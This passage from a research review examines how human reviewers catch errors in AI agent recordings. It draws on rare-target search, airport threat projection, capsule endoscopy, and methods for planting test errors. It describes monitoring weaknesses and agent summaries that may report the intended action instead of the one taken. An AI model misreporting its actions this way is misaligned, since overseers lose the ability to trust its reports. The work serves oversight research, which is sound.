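| Plan first, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, which put the plan first, was among the worst for finding errors and produced many false alarms. Readers who see a plan may assume that the work followed it. That would fit the "reasonable process" explanations in the flowchart study, but Lim and colleagues didn't test the cause, and the formats also differed in wording and length.

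The percentages are also less precise than they look. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, and only some of the examples had errors, so each detection rate is based on fewer than 50 judgments. All six examples were versions of the same problem, so someone who had just read a correct version could spot an error in the next one by comparing them. Reviewers of agent recordings don't normally have a correct version to compare against.

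*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing full and condensed records with planted errors, but its reviewers were AI models rather than people. The researchers planted five changes in each of 100 software projects, all contradicting the project's documentation. In one example, a program that should have counted only exact matches counted answers with a similar meaning. The projects' existing tests still passed after each change, so a reviewer couldn't rely on them. Eight AI models looked for the changes, either in the original material or in a view that showed selected, related pieces of code next to the matching documentation. All eight scored at least as well with the selected view as with the original material on each of the three measures.

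This is good evidence that a condensed view can make planted errors easier for an AI to find. Fixed rules built the view from the code itself and kept links to the source, which gave it an advantage over a summary written by the agent. Sun and colleagues also tested the models on 100 real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The gains were mostly smaller, and one model scored slightly lower on two of the three measures with the organised view. This test covers only the kind of decision that a user eventually noticed, so it can't measure how well either view exposes errors that users never find.

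## How rarity and warnings change what reviewers catch

In the experiments on checking agents' answers, at least half of the outputs were wrong, and participants knew that someone was studying how they checked. A reviewer at work might check fifty good bookings before seeing a bad one, with no reason to expect it that day. Both differences could lead people to catch a larger share of errors in an experiment than at work.

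### Programmers who missed silent defects

People can miss many errors even when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They asked the agent to write a function, ran hidden automatic checks, and handed over the code once it passed and they were satisfied with it. Two of each person's tasks began with correct code. Two began with code that failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two contained a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

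In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when one ended just as the next began.

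Not every unresolved defect was a miss. The researchers used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to trace how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
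| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The first four rows total 39 misses, a miss rate of 55%. In 34 of those, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. When participants did produce it, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those who missed a defect were checking the wrong thing. A reviewer who pages through every screenshot of the Boston booking without comparing the date with the request makes a similar mistake.

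Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) that left a defect unresolved. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on unresolved tasks and 10.8 minutes on resolved ones. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that more checking would have caught more defects.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (on a five-point scale) for the one they caught. Thoroughness ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people give higher ratings than others.

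### What a visible failure or bad news does

Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The failure seems to have made people more careful, and a single success seems to have been enough to undo that.

The samples are very small, though. The 11 attempts came from six people, and the Wilson intervals are wide even if every attempt is treated as independent, running from 31% to 69% for the first rate and from 2% to 38% for the second. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was (p = 0.020), but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

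Overall, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. This comparison is blurred because everyone went through the same order of conditions twice, so in the second round even the "before" tasks followed the visible failure from the first round.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round (over 90% did in both), but they recognised the defect 54% of the time, up from 31%. One participant had failed a task that seemed to have gone well and began to suspect "a trap in the questions." Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no group did both rounds without seeing results. Even so, reviewers in a seeded-error study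 may behave differently if they are shown the planted errors halfway through.

### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rarity much more thoroughly with pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. The effect is slow to study because at 1% prevalence a person has to search 2,000 images to encounter 20 tools.

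Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, also found that people missed more targets when targets were rarer. Participants missed 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%, even though the instructions had warned everyone that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Telling people what to look for, as Braz and colleagues did in their code review experiment, probably helps more.

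Rarity affects experts at work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

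The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only thing that changed. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses at work. They may be right, but three hours of concentrated reading differs from an ordinary day in other ways too. The combined difference is still useful for predicting a miss rate at work, since a seeded-error study in a laboratory would also change both how rare errors are and whether reviewers know they are in a study.

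### Stricter standards or shorter searches

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who see one empty image after another start giving up sooner, before they have had time to find a target. Another possibility is that they search just as long but want stronger evidence before they report anything. Psychologists call this a shift in criterion and distinguish it from a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. With H for the share of targets reported and F for the false alarm rate:

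sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a higher criterion reports fewer things, whether or not they are targets.

In the laboratory, the radiologists reported 88% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 27%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.79 and a criterion of −0.28. At work, they reported 70% of cancers with a false alarm rate of 20%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16. If only the criterion had changed, reporting 70% of cancers would have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%. The radiologists seem to have been both stricter and less sensitive at work, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be confident that their sensitivity was lower.

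Much more evidence suggests that low prevalence shifts the criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

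People who stop searching sooner also answer "absent" more often, so a shift in criterion doesn't rule out early quitting. Response times help separate the two. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the time people took to answer "absent" also varied with prevalence, and concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence people require and when they give up.

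Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people sometimes see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. They let half of their participants correct the previous answer, and misses at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%. But searches in that experiment took less than three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Slips are even less likely to explain a reviewer's wrong verdict after several minutes with a recording.

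Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly attribute missed rare targets to drifting attention. That explanation seems very plausible for someone watching pages load.

Feedback also makes the laboratory results harder to apply. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone reviewing agents' work seldom gets such prompt feedback, so rarity may affect them less. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which rarity had an effect only when people got feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and misses still tripled.

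### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airports already do something similar to planting errors in daily work. Real bombs almost never turn up in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales point out that the basic idea predates airport screening, quoting a 1964 remark about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

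*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a system that adds an artificial threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system immediately indicates whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records the share of artificial threats that each screener finds, and in the European Union a screener who falls below a threshold needs extra training. The system can't easily measure false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

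Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. In the first six months, it took 93 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7. If a test of a given length has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

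new reliability = k × r/[1 + (k − 1) × r]

By this formula, scores based on 20 projections would have a reliability of 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in scores would be due to chance. Twenty planted errors per person are therefore far too few to rank individual reviewers, at least if reviewers differ about as much as these screeners did.

Auditors regularly tried to smuggle prohibited items past the same screeners, and the screeners who found more artificial threats also caught more of these items. But screeners overall caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the artificial threats. Projection can therefore show which screeners are better at the job while understating how much they all miss.

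In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) looked for the reasons by testing 83 screeners on 600 projected images. Some threats were easier to spot because they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered much more, because the system often put threats in trays of loose items or other simple images. Without those images, detection was about 10 points lower. A planted error can therefore look genuine and still be too easy to catch because of where it is placed.

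It is harder to say whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. Detection of artificial threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate real improvement from growing familiarity with the images, and they had no comparison group that worked without projection. They also warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item isn't artificial may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

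Laboratory attempts to reduce the misses caused by rarity have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments in which Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including forcing people to slow down, having two people search together, and adding common targets to improve detection of rare ones. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening, which is a demanding comparison because double screening is itself a way to reduce misses.

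Frequent artificial threats may also keep people alert only to the kinds they see often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 illegal items to find. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If agent reviewers are similar, regularly planting wrong dates will do little to help them notice unwanted insurance.

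### From a laboratory miss rate to a working one

None of these search experiments used recordings of agents, so applying their results to agent review is an inference. The inference is reasonable for rare errors, because the effect appears with students, radiologists and airport screeners. If an agent adds unwanted insurance to one booking in 200, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those errors than they would in a test where half the recordings contain errors. Rarity should matter much less for an agent that gets a third of its tasks wrong.

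Suppose the company whose reviewers reported 12 errors last month tests them in a laboratory, and they miss 12% of planted errors, as the radiologists did. The company would estimate that there were about 14 errors last month (12/0.88) and that reviewers missed two. But if reviewers miss 30% at work, there were about 17 errors (12/0.70) and they missed five.

Mills's method avoids part of this problem when the planted errors and the agents' own errors are in the same batch. The planted errors make reviewers more alert to both kinds, so the two detection rates can stay similar and the estimate for that batch can still be right. But the miss rate can be wrong when the company applies it to ordinary batches, which have no planted errors to make reviewers more alert.

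Making planted errors as rare as real ones takes a lot of reviewing time. At 1% prevalence, 20 planted errors require 2,000 recordings, or about 400 hours of footage for each reviewer at the twelve-minute average in *AgentHorizon*. Most experiments will have to use a larger share of faulty recordings, or slip a few into real work over several months as Evans and colleagues did.

Rarity could change which view has the lower miss rate, because it may add more misses to one view than to the other. In the invented example, reviewers missed 40% of errors with full footage and 48% with the weaker keyframes. If people watch footage less closely when errors are rare, their detection rate for visible errors might fall from 60% to 40%. With keyframes there is less to watch, so that rate might fall only from 80% to 70%, and lucky guesses about errors the keyframes don't show might fall from 10% to 5%.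 The miss rate would then be 60% with full footage and 56% with keyframes, so reviewers would miss more errors with full footage at work even though they missed fewer with it in the experiment.

Some evidence suggests that people watching video overlook rare events. In simulated surveillance with several cameras, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). But that figure has no keyframe group for comparison, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early quitting doesn't explain the misses when the display moves. Rarity could just as well cause more misses with keyframes than with video. Approving a set of six screenshots every few seconds is close to the original laboratory task, with the same temptation to answer "nothing wrong" before looking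 properly.

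## Full and condensed readings of the same medical video

Doctors who examine the small intestine can also read either the full footage or a short selection from it. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a camera about the size of a large pill, which takes pictures as it passes through the gut. Doctors often use it to look for the source of bleeding when examinations from both ends of the gut have found nothing. According to *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool* (Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues, 2026), a standard recording has about 50,000 images and takes 30 minutes to two hours to read. A lesion (a patch of abnormal tissue) may appear in only a few of those images.

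Readers also get tired. Beg, Card and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of reader fatigue on the accuracy of capsule endoscopy interpretation*, had 32 people read six recordings in one sitting to test whether they detected fewer lesions as they went on. Devanand and colleagues cite a fall of up to 20% after a single recording.

Several manufacturers therefore sell software that shortens the video, and researchers usually test it by paired reading. One doctor reads the full video, and another reads the shortened version without knowing what the first one found. Because both readings cover the same patients, neither version can benefit from easier cases. The doctors are usually different people, though, so a difference in their skill can still cause a gap between the readings.

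### How 86% became 97%

Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues (*New Generation Express View*, 2022) used paired reading with 126 patients at six Italian hospitals and analysed data from 122 of them. The Express View software searches for abnormal-looking images and drops repetitive ones. It removed 94.8% of the images, and the median reading time fell from 71 minutes to 13.

The two readings agreed on 105 patients, 62 with a lesion and 43 without. In another 10 patients only the full reading found a lesion, and in 7 only the Express View reading did. Piccirelli and colleagues first treated the full reading as the truth. It had found lesions in 72 patients, and Express View readers had found them in 62 of those, a sensitivity of 86%. (Sensitivity is the share of lesions found, so the miss rate is 14%.)

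Three experts then reviewed the videos of the 17 patients on whom the readings disagreed. All seven lesions that only the Express View readers had reported were real. Of the ten that only the readers of the full video had reported, one was a false alarm and two were missing from the short video because the software had cut them. The other seven were in the short video, but the reader had overlooked them. The experts counted those seven as successes for Express View, which brought its total to 76 of 78 patients, or 97%.

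The 97% therefore measures coverage and gives little indication of how many lesions a doctor will notice. Against the experts' final list, the Express View readers found lesions in 69 of the 78 patients (88%) and the full readers found them in 71 (91%).

Even as a measure of coverage, 97% may be too high. Nobody re-examined the 105 patients on whom the readings agreed. If the software cut a lesion that the full reader also overlooked, the patient was recorded as healthy and the software's mistake was not counted. Piccirelli and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the assumption that the readings were correct when they agreed. The experts also knew there was something to look for, so an ordinary reader might not have had a fair chance of spotting every lesion they could see in the short video.

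### Earlier software and the hundred-frame view

QuickView, an older tool, shortens a video by selecting images by their pattern and colour. *Can we shorten the small-bowel capsule reading time* (Saurin, Lapalus and colleagues, 2012) compared it with full reading on 106 videos from 12 centres. Each method missed seven lesions. All seven missed in full reading were in the video, but four of the seven missed with QuickView were absent from the shortened version, so better software could have prevented only those four misses.

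In *Can we reduce capsule endoscopy reading times?*, Westerhof, Koornstra and Weersma found that QuickView cut the median reading time from 17.0 minutes to 4.4, with a miss rate of 8%. Removing every second image cut it to 10.2 minutes, with a miss rate of 2%. One doctor read the full videos and another read the reduced ones, so the miss rates partly reflect differences in how the two doctors read.

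As with the Boston booking, the result depends on what is counted. *QuickView* also shortens videos of the colon, and *Is “QuickView” video preview software of colon capsule endoscopy reliable* reports which polyps still appeared in the short video. At a setting of 30%, the short video included at least one image of 89% of the larger polyps. At the much stricter setting of 10%, it still showed at least one larger polyp in 98% of the patients who had any. Finding one larger polyp is enough to send a patient for treatment, but a reviewer has to find every error in a booking to correct it fully.

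The closest match to keyframes is TOP100, which picks the 100 images most likely to show something important. Devanand and colleagues had an expert read only those images for 1,374 examinations and compared the findings with the original full readings. Doctors reached a diagnosis in 36.0% of examinations with the full video and 27.5% with the 100 images. The miss rates depended heavily on the type of lesion:

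| Finding | Missed with 100 images | Reports from the 100 images that the full reading did not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 36% | 29% |
| Enlarged blood vessels | 42% | 26% |
| Ulcers | 45% | 18% |
| Erosions (shallow sores) | 57% | 40% |
| Tumours and polyps | 80% | 32% |
| Bulges | 91% | 50% |

These results are far worse than those for Express View, but we can't tell from the study which of the missed lesions the software left out and which the expert overlooked. No one settled the disagreements either, so some of the unconfirmed reports in the last column may be real lesions that the full reader missed, as all seven such reports were in the Express View study.

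### When readers find more in the short version

Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, tested a newer system, ProScan, on 133 patients from 14 European centres. It cut the average video from 28,810 images to 1,199. Readers of the short version found lesions that might bleed in 98 patients (73.7%), while readers of the full video found them in 83 (62.4%). Reading the small bowel images took an average of 3.8 minutes with the short version and 33.7 minutes with the full video.

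A board of five experts compared the two sets of findings and arrived at a total of 364 lesions. With this total and the Express View figures, we can fill in the formula from the first section, where c is coverage and d1 is the detection rate when the evidence is shown. No reader could report a lesion that the video didn't show, so d0 is zero.

| Reading | c | d1 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccirelli and colleagues, full video | 78 of 78 patients | 71 of 78 (91%) | 9% |
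| Piccirelli and colleagues, short video | 76 of 78 (97%) | 69 of 76 (91%) | 12% |
| Spada and colleagues, full video | 364 of 364 lesions | 236 of 364 (65%) | 35% |
| Spada and colleagues, short video | 362 of 364 (99.5%) | 320 of 362 (88%) | 12% |

Express View saved time but did not make readers more likely to notice what was on the screen. With ProScan, d1 rose from 65% to 88%, and this gain far outweighed the loss of the two lesions that the software cut.

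Much of the short video's gain could come from two other features of the test rather than from its shorter length. ProScan draws a blue box around whatever it classifies as abnormal, and the protocol had readers go through the short video at 2 to 5 images per second instead of 10. Most of the extra lesions were of uncertain importance. Readers found the most worrying kind in 58 patients with the short video and 55 with the full one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the other finds were red spots, which Spada and colleagues say doctors now consider irrelevant. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, a 2025 review, still describes the benefits to patients as uncertain.

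*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026) tested boxes without any cutting. Two doctors each read about half of 249 videos with boxes and the other half without, and the whole video was available either way. With boxes, the average time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7 and the share of the 1,550 lesions they found rose from 86.4% to 98.8%, so marking alone can reduce misses a lot.

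But the doctors recorded no lesions that the software had failed to box. There may have been almost nothing left to find, since the researchers had set the software to flag anything remotely suspicious and it drew about 1,470 boxes per video. Or the doctors may have stopped looking outside the boxes, much as the programmers who started from ChatGPT's review seemed to concentrate on the lines it had flagged. The study can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a lesion that the software didn't box could get onto the list only if the doctor reading without boxes happened to find it.

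Other recent results mostly favour AI-assisted reading. *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems* (Cortegoso Valdivia, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) combined six studies, including the one by Spada and colleagues. In the four studies that reported results per patient, sensitivity was 93% to 100% with AI and 75% to 89% without. Average reading time was 4.7 minutes with AI and 56.7 minutes without.

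In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), a study of 242 patients at two British centres, AI halved the reading time but didn't reduce misses. Sensitivity was 95.3% with AI and 96.5% without it. False alarms fell from 14.7% to 3.5% with AI.

The evidence on false alarms is otherwise hard to interpret. The four studies in the meta-analysis recorded one false alarm among roughly 2,450 healthy patients, whereas *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* cites a pooled false alarm rate of 46% with AI. The figures may differ because some researchers count the software's mistakes and others count only the doctor's. In the study by Miyazono and colleagues, 63% of the boxes didn't match any lesion, but the doctors dismissed nearly all of them.

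### The reference standard problem

Suppose a video contains 100 lesions. The full reader and the condensed reader each find 80, with 70 lesions on both lists. Each reader therefore has a miss rate of 20%.

If researchers treat the full reading as the truth, the full reader scores 100% by definition, and the 20 lesions that reader missed aren't counted as lesions. The condensed reader scores 70 out of 80, or 88%, and the ten real lesions that only this reader found count as false alarms. Even a condensed reader who found all 100 lesions could only tie with the full reader, and would have 20 false alarms.

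Having experts settle the disagreements helps a lot, because the ten extra lesions now count. The list grows to 90 lesions, and each reader found 80 of them. But the ten lesions that neither reader reported are still missing from the list, so each reader appears to miss 11% of lesions when the true rate is 20%.

The same thing probably happened in the ProScan study. Each of the board's 364 lesions had been reported by at least one of the two readers, and 192 had been reported by both. The capture-recapture formula used for software defects estimates a total of 236 × 320/192, or about 393. Both readers would then have missed another 29 lesions, and the miss rates would be about 40% for the full video and 19% for the short one, instead of 35% and 12%. The true total is probably higher, since a lesion that is hard for one doctor to see tends to be hard for others too.

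Doctors could check some cases by passing a longer endoscope deep into the small bowel. Spada and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to do this to patients who show no sign of needing it.

Another option is to start from lesions that are already known. *Detection of Lesions During Capsule Endoscopy*, as summarised in *Speed matters* (2012) on the medical blog gutsandgrowth, tested 17 doctors on clips from 24 examinations. Eighteen of the clips contained a lesion, visible in fewer than 0.1% of the images. The doctors found about 45% of the lesions in three of the four display modes, and 25% in the fastest single-image mode. They missed 31% of enlarged blood vessels, 54% of masses and polyps, 62% of ulcers and erosions, and 83% of blood. Experience hardly helped, and the doctor who found the fewest lesions (17%) had read more than 11,000 recordings.

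A study that took full reading as the truth could never have produced those figures. They also make QuickView look better. It showed 11 of the 18 lesions, which is poor coverage, but a reader who noticed three-quarters of those 11 would have matched the 45% that doctors typically found in the full clips. (The lesions were unusually brief, so ordinary miss rates should be lower.)

However, the experiment could include only lesions that somebody had already found, so it leaves out any that everyone overlooks. Planted errors don't have this limitation, because they stay on the list even if every reviewer misses them. Reviewers who watch the full footage can then turn out to miss more errors than those who see only keyframes. The agent's own mistakes in the same recordings would still need some other check.

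### A wrong date is not an ulcer

The capsule results are probably too optimistic a guide to agent recordings. A doctor can recognize an ulcer without knowing anything about the patient. The doctors in the study by Miyazono and colleagues didn't know the patients' symptoms and still found 86.4% of the lesions without help. But a reviewer of an agent recording has to know what the user asked for to recognize that June 13 is the wrong date.

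Lesions also tend to stay in view for longer. The software that Miyazono and colleagues tested drew an average of 86 boxes per lesion, although a few widespread lesions may account for many of them. If a lesion appears in two consecutive images, removing every second image will still leave one that shows it, which helps explain why Westerhof and colleagues found a miss rate of only 2%. Removing every second screenshot would have a 50% chance of removing an insurance box that was visible in only one.

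Lesions were also common, and reviewers miss more when targets are rare. By the experts' count, 64% of patients in the Express View study and 79% in the ProScan study had a lesion. None of this software writes an account of what happened, so the capsule studies offer no evidence about agent-labelled summaries.

The TOP100 results give some idea of what happens when an error looks normal. Devanand and colleagues attribute the high miss rates for polyps largely to their subtle shape and their resemblance to the surrounding tissue. Bulges, with a miss rate of 91%, may well be missed for the same reasons. Software that selects images because they look abnormal would be even less likely to keep a frame showing a neatly ticked insurance box.

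## How to plant wrong values and unintended steps in a recording

Unlike capsule endoscopy researchers, who have to work with whatever lesions their patients have, researchers who study agent recordings can create the errors themselves. They can edit the stored images and log of a session that went well, replay the session with one step changed, or alter the task or website so that a real agent goes wrong.

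### Editing the images and the log

Suppose a clean recording shows an agent booking the Boston flight for June 3, 2027, without insurance, for $214. Painting a tick into the insurance box takes a minute in an image editor. But if the payment page still shows $214, a careful reviewer will conclude that the agent didn't buy the insurance. Each planted error has to stay consistent through every layer of the recording:

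| Layer | Wrong date | Insurance box ticked by the agent | Insurance box ticked by the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels at the moment of the error | The calendar highlights June 13 | The box changes from empty to ticked | The box is already ticked when the page loads |
| Action log | The click has the coordinates of the 13 | There is one extra click, with its own time and step number | There is no entry |
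| Later pages | Every page shows June 13, with that day's flights and fares | The total is $243 | The total is $243 |
| Final message | It may give June 13, give June 3 or leave out the date | Any price in it is probably $243 | Any price in it is probably $243 |

The first three layers have to agree with each other. The final message can differ from them, because an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake may still report June 3.

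Changing a date that appears on forty screens takes much more editing than changing a box that appears on one. The editor also has to change the weekday (June 3, 2027 is a Thursday, but June 13 is a Sunday) and any date in the page's web address.

Small differences in format can also give an edit away. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, corrupted some of the results that AI agents received from a calculator, for example by adding 1 or swapping two digits. In their chemistry task, only the corrupted results were rounded to four decimal places, and they acknowledge that an agent could have exploited this difference.

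Researchers can plant errors by changing the request instead of the images. Lù and colleagues had people record pairs of nearly identical tasks, then swapped the instructions. One of their recordings shows a pentagon in a logo, while the swapped instruction asks for a triangle. For the Boston trip, researchers could record a session that correctly books June 13 with insurance, then pair it with a request for June 3 that doesn't mention insurance. The session would then contain a wrong date and an unintended step, without any edited images. The same recording can also serve as a correct session when paired with its original request, so reviewers can't use oddities in the images to tell which version is wrong.

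This realism takes a lot of work. The contractor reported spending four hours making each recording, before any review. Swapping is also harder with recordings made by agents, because an agent's notes and final message may reveal the swap by repeating the original request, as in "Booked June 13 as you asked".

### Replaying the session with one wrong step

A scripted replay lets the website produce the consequences of the error. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used this method to test AI judges on customer-support sessions. A script first handled each request correctly. A program then changed one step, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and reran all the steps in a fresh copy of the support system, so the system's responses after the change were all genuine.

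For the booking, a script would click the 13 instead of the 3 on a practice airline site, and the site would generate the matching flights, total and confirmation. Most of the effort goes into building the site and the script, and adding another error then takes only a small change. June 13 may have different flights, so a click at a fixed position could select the wrong one. To avoid this, the script can look for the flight by name, or the researchers can offer the same flights on both days.

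The final message needs separate treatment because the website doesn't generate it. Mohammadi kept the messages from the correct sessions, so in 75 of the 300 faulty sessions the message gave the authorised refund although the script had refunded a different amount. A real agent working in the same system stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund messages. A reviewer could notice the mismatch in the scripted sessions and catch an error that a real agent's message would not have exposed.

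One solution is to have a script make the mistake and then have a real agent finish the session and write the message. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *CUA-Recovery* by giving agents half-finished sessions that already contained an error, without warning them. The agents recognised a problem in 7.8% to 44.0% of cases, depending on the agent and how long ago the error had happened. Agents would therefore probably leave most planted errors uncorrected, and researchers could discard the sessions in which the agent fixed the error.

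A script may also click at unusually regular intervals. Researchers should make the clean recordings with the same script and handover, so that reviewers can't tell from the timing which sessions contain errors.

### Getting a real agent to make the mistake

The most realistic errors are the ones agents make unprompted. Researchers can make such errors more likely by changing the website. *SusBench* adds manipulative designs to 55 real consumer websites, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* includes a checkout page with an advertising box that the user has to notice and untick.

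In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces, including one for short-term lodging. Every page draws on the same product records, so the price an agent sees on the product page matches the price at checkout. Two researchers compared each marketplace with the real platform it imitated, and the team fixed every difference they flagged.

With all manipulative designs switched off, one agent bought the right product in 60 out of 60 runs. When the site preselected or favoured add-ons, bundles and upgrades, the agent failed in 6 out of 60. At that rate, collecting 20 errors would take about 200 runs. Those runs would cost only around $280 at the roughly $1.41 per task that Hu and colleagues paid for commercial agents on a different set of tasks, but someone would have to check all 200 recordings.

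Stronger agents would need more runs to produce the same number of failures. With eight kinds of manipulative design used together, the agent failed in 48% of runs at low reasoning effort and 10% at high effort. Researchers also have little control over when the error happens or whether the agent makes another one in the same session. They can't show reviewers the same session without the error, because a run on the unmanipulated site is a different session.

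Scripted replay with a handover is probably the best choice for wrong dates and extra clicks. A manipulated website is better for a preselected box, because the error is that the agent overlooks something. Editing images makes sense mainly when researchers have recordings from a site they can't rebuild.

### Condense the recording after planting the error

The order of the work matters more than the method. Researchers should plant the error, produce the complete recording, and only then generate the keyframes and the summary, using the software and settings that reviewers would have in practice.

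Researchers who choose the keyframes by hand also choose the coverage, meaning the share of errors the frames show. In the invented example from the first section, reviewers caught 80% of the errors the frames showed and 10% of the errors they didn't show. The measured miss rate would therefore be 20% if the chosen frames showed every error and 90% if they showed none. Neither rate would measure how well the keyframe software selects frames.

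Summaries have the same problem, and the planting method limits which kind of summary a study can test. If a company's reviewers read the agent's own account, the study needs an agent that worked on the faulty session. If an agent booked June 3 and its screenshots were edited afterwards to show a different date, its account will still say June 3. A separate model can summarise the edited recording, but then the study tests that model's summaries instead of the agent's.

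Summaries can also vary from run to run. Adeniji and colleagues ran one model twice on 432 questions with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and on 8% of the questions one answer was right and the other wrong. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how many summaries to generate per recording and use all of them, so that they aren't tempted to keep generating until one suits the experiment.

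### Three kinds of label

For the wrong date, the summary's description of the step could take one of three forms:

- **It reports the error.** "Selected June 13." A reviewer who remembers the request can catch this.
- **It leaves the error out.** "Selected the travel date." The reviewer has no evidence either way.
- **It describes the intended action.** "Selected June 3." This misleads the reviewer.

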